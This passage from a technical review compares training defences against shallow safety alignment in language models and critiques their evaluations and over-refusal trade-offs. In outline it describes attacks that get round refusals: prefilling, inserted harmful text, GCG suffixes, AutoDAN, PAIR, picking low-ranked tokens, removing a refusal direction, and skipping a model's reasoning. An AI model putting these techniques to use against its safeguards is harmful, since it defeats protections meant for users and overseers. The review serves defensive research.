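Here $h_{\text{next}}$ is the next $n$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $c$ ranges over four common refusal openings. Dividing by length makes the two terms comparable. Suppose the harmful tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 at each of two positions, while the tokens of the best refusal opening have a typical probability of 0.1 at the first position and 0.4 at the second. The scores are 1.61 and 0.22, so the model trains on the first position, where it is worst at recovering, with the complete refusal as the target.

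The table compares the two kinds of training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with attack success rates in percent.

| Training | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | Prefilled, 25 tokens | Prefilled, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Worst-case | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

Worst-case training is far better against insertion but no better against prefilling. On Gemma-2-9B it was clearly worse against prefilling, with attack success rates of 13.8% to 29.2%, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% for the other method. Each method works best when the harmful text appears in the same position as in its training, which casts some doubt on the idea that either one teaches a general ability to abandon harmful text.

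It is also unclear how much the search for the worst position contributes. Lyu and colleagues did not include a model trained on randomly chosen insertions, so the improvement could come from the new positions alone.

Worst-case training reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5%. The test did not include the model with ordinary recovery training, on which GCG's success rate was 3.5% in Coalson and Hong's experiment, so it doesn't show that worst-case training is better against suffixes. The insertion attacks in the evaluation used random positions instead of searching for the trained model's remaining weak points. Lyu and colleagues mixed harmless examples into the training to preserve usefulness, but they report no measure of usefulness or over-refusal. They present the method as a first step.

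### Targeted completion

The contrastive decoding experiment by Bach and colleagues needed the base model to run alongside the aligned one. Targeted completion builds a similar effect into the weights. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose scores exaggerate the difference between the aligned model and its base:

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

If the aligned model gives a token a score of 3 and the base model gives it 1, the teacher gives it 3.4. In harmful contexts, training also penalises the squared scores of the 100 tokens that the base model scores highest relative to the aligned model.

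That squared penalty is an odd choice for suppressing tokens because it pushes every score towards zero, so a token with a score of −3 would become more likely. It may work in practice because the tokens that matter have positive scores, or because the teacher accounts for most of the effect, but Bach and colleagues don't report separate results for the penalty and the teacher.

The method cut the success rate of prefilling as follows.

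| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

These are large reductions, although prefilling still worked on Qwen2.5 almost half the time. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded 0.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% after recovery training, but there were too few successes in either case for the difference to mean much.

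Among Qwen3-8B's 384 replies to a harmful prefix, the number that included reasoning about safety and ended safely also rose from 9 to 196. Bach and colleagues interpret this as better deliberation, but it could equally be a side effect of refusing more often, since a model that refuses tends to explain why.

Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points. Those benchmarks measure knowledge and common sense, not whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests. The evaluation also did not include an attack designed around the method, such as one that searches for harmful wording outside the penalised tokens.

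### Low probability, high rank

Recovery training makes harmful text less likely, which protects a model only if the attacker samples from it normally. Someone who runs the model locally can choose each token, including unlikely ones.

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, exploits this gap. Suppose that after a harmful opening, a retrained model gives "I" a probability of 0.97 as the start of a refusal, and gives a word that would continue the harmful answer only 0.002. Sampling will almost never produce the second word, but it may still be the third most likely token, so an attacker who looks down the ranked list can select it and repeat the process. The paper reports that this attack, which is adapted to recovery training, extracts harmful content from models trained that way.

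The proposed remedy is to match the order of the candidate tokens as well as their probabilities. After a harmful opening, a well-trained model should rank the next tokens as it would at the start of an ordinary refusal, with harmful continuations far down the list. The researchers approach this indirectly, by adding a training term that limits the model's attention to the harmful prefix and so reduces the prefix's influence on what comes next.

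Under the new attack, this improved the average StrongREJECT score by up to 4.7 times across three open models. A person who can pick tokens can also fine-tune the weights or remove a refusal direction, so even a perfect ranking would block only one of several attacks. If the effect spread beyond harmful text, a model that ignores part of its own reply could also have trouble with legitimate uses of prefilling, such as continuing an interrupted answer.

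### Refusal that survives the loss of a direction

Removing one direction from the residual stream stops most refusals in ordinary chat models. Coalson and Hong call this a fail-open design, because the model complies when one part fails. They propose fail-closed alignment, in which a model still refuses when part of its refusal mechanism is missing.

Training runs for ten rounds. Each round searches for a direction whose removal stops refusal, using the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues. It then removes that direction and all the earlier ones from the residual stream on harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

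$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ are orthonormal and span all the directions found so far. With a single direction, this is the removal Arditi and colleagues used. On harmless prompts, the method removes nothing and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a variant trained by removing only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. The 1% result is partly expected, because the model practised refusing under the same removal, but the contrast shows that removing the earlier directions during training matters. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts, so it would be an overstatement to call the ten directions independent mechanisms. The researchers suggest that the later rounds taught the model to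 refuse in ways that a linear direction doesn't capture.

Jailbreaks also weakened the directions unevenly. AutoDAN and PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the request, weakened the first two directions by more than half and the next three by 25% to 45%. GCG weakened all five by 10% to 15%.

This defence is one of the better-tested ones. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR were each run directly against the defended models, and three more attacks used fixed or general rewrites. The six attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models, compared with 11.1% for recovery training and 2.1% for latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse regardless. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% was not statistically significant. One attack that scrambles word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B.

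These searches adapted to the new weights but still optimised for their usual targets, such as an affirmative opening. A harder test would be a suffix optimised to suppress all of the active directions at once. The six attacks also change only the request, so their average doesn't measure how well the models recover from a harmful opening.

After fail-closed training, accuracy on general benchmarks averaged 62.9%, about half a point below the original models. Over-refusal changed more. The share of XSTest prompts answered fell from an average of 92% to 80%, and for Llama-2 from 72% to 46%. Recovery training did much worse, with an average of 59% answered. However, fail-closed training included 200 XSTest prompts, and the test used 50 others from the same set, so over-refusal may be higher on prompts less similar to the training data.

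### Joining harm recognition to refusal

*HARC* starts from the finding that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. The method fine-tunes the model so that both directions are active whenever the content is harmful. For a harmful prompt, the loss at a chosen layer is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and $m$ is the level that both should reach. For harmless prompts, a matching loss pushes both down to zero or below. The same terms apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because some attacks hide the harm in the request and it becomes recognisable only as the model writes. The model also trains on written refusals, and a KL penalty protects its answers to harmless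 requests.

The loss does not link the two directions, although the name suggests a link. If $m$ is 0.3 and a prompt has a harm value of 0.4 and a refusal value of 0.1, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the weak refusal signal. It would still be 0.2 if the harm value were 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that the coupling arises only indirectly, as training proceeds and they recompute the directions. After training, the two directions were more similar in the chosen layers and later ones.

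*HARC* reports that the attack success rate, averaged over four jailbreaks, fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B. It also reports less over-refusal than in the original models and about the same overall helpfulness, which would be an unusually small trade-off.

The researchers assumed an attacker who can send messages and adapt the wording from turn to turn, but can't prefill a reply or use the model's gradients to search for a suffix. The results therefore don't show whether the method helps against either of these two attacks, which exposed shallow alignment. Because the method uses reply tokens, there is reason to expect some protection against prefilling, at least near the start of the reply. The loss doesn't cover harm that first appears after the 32nd token.

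### An assessment in place of a refusal opening

*ShallowDefend* leaves the start of a reply as the most influential part and tries to use it better by having the model write its assessment and decision there. A stock opening such as "I cannot" is short, and an attacker can replace it with a few other words. An assessment has to refer to what the user asked, and the rest of the reply can draw on it.

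The researchers tested the method against adapted attacks in which they fixed the model's decision themselves. The protection was uneven, and Qwen3-8B gained much less than Llama when harmful text followed a decision to refuse. A correct assessment is evidently not enough if the model's later output doesn't depend on it.

Even when the format works, it delays the answer to every harmless request because the model must produce an assessment first. An attacker who controls the reply can also try to skip the assessment, much as Struppek and colleagues got past GPT-OSS's safeguards by skipping its reasoning.
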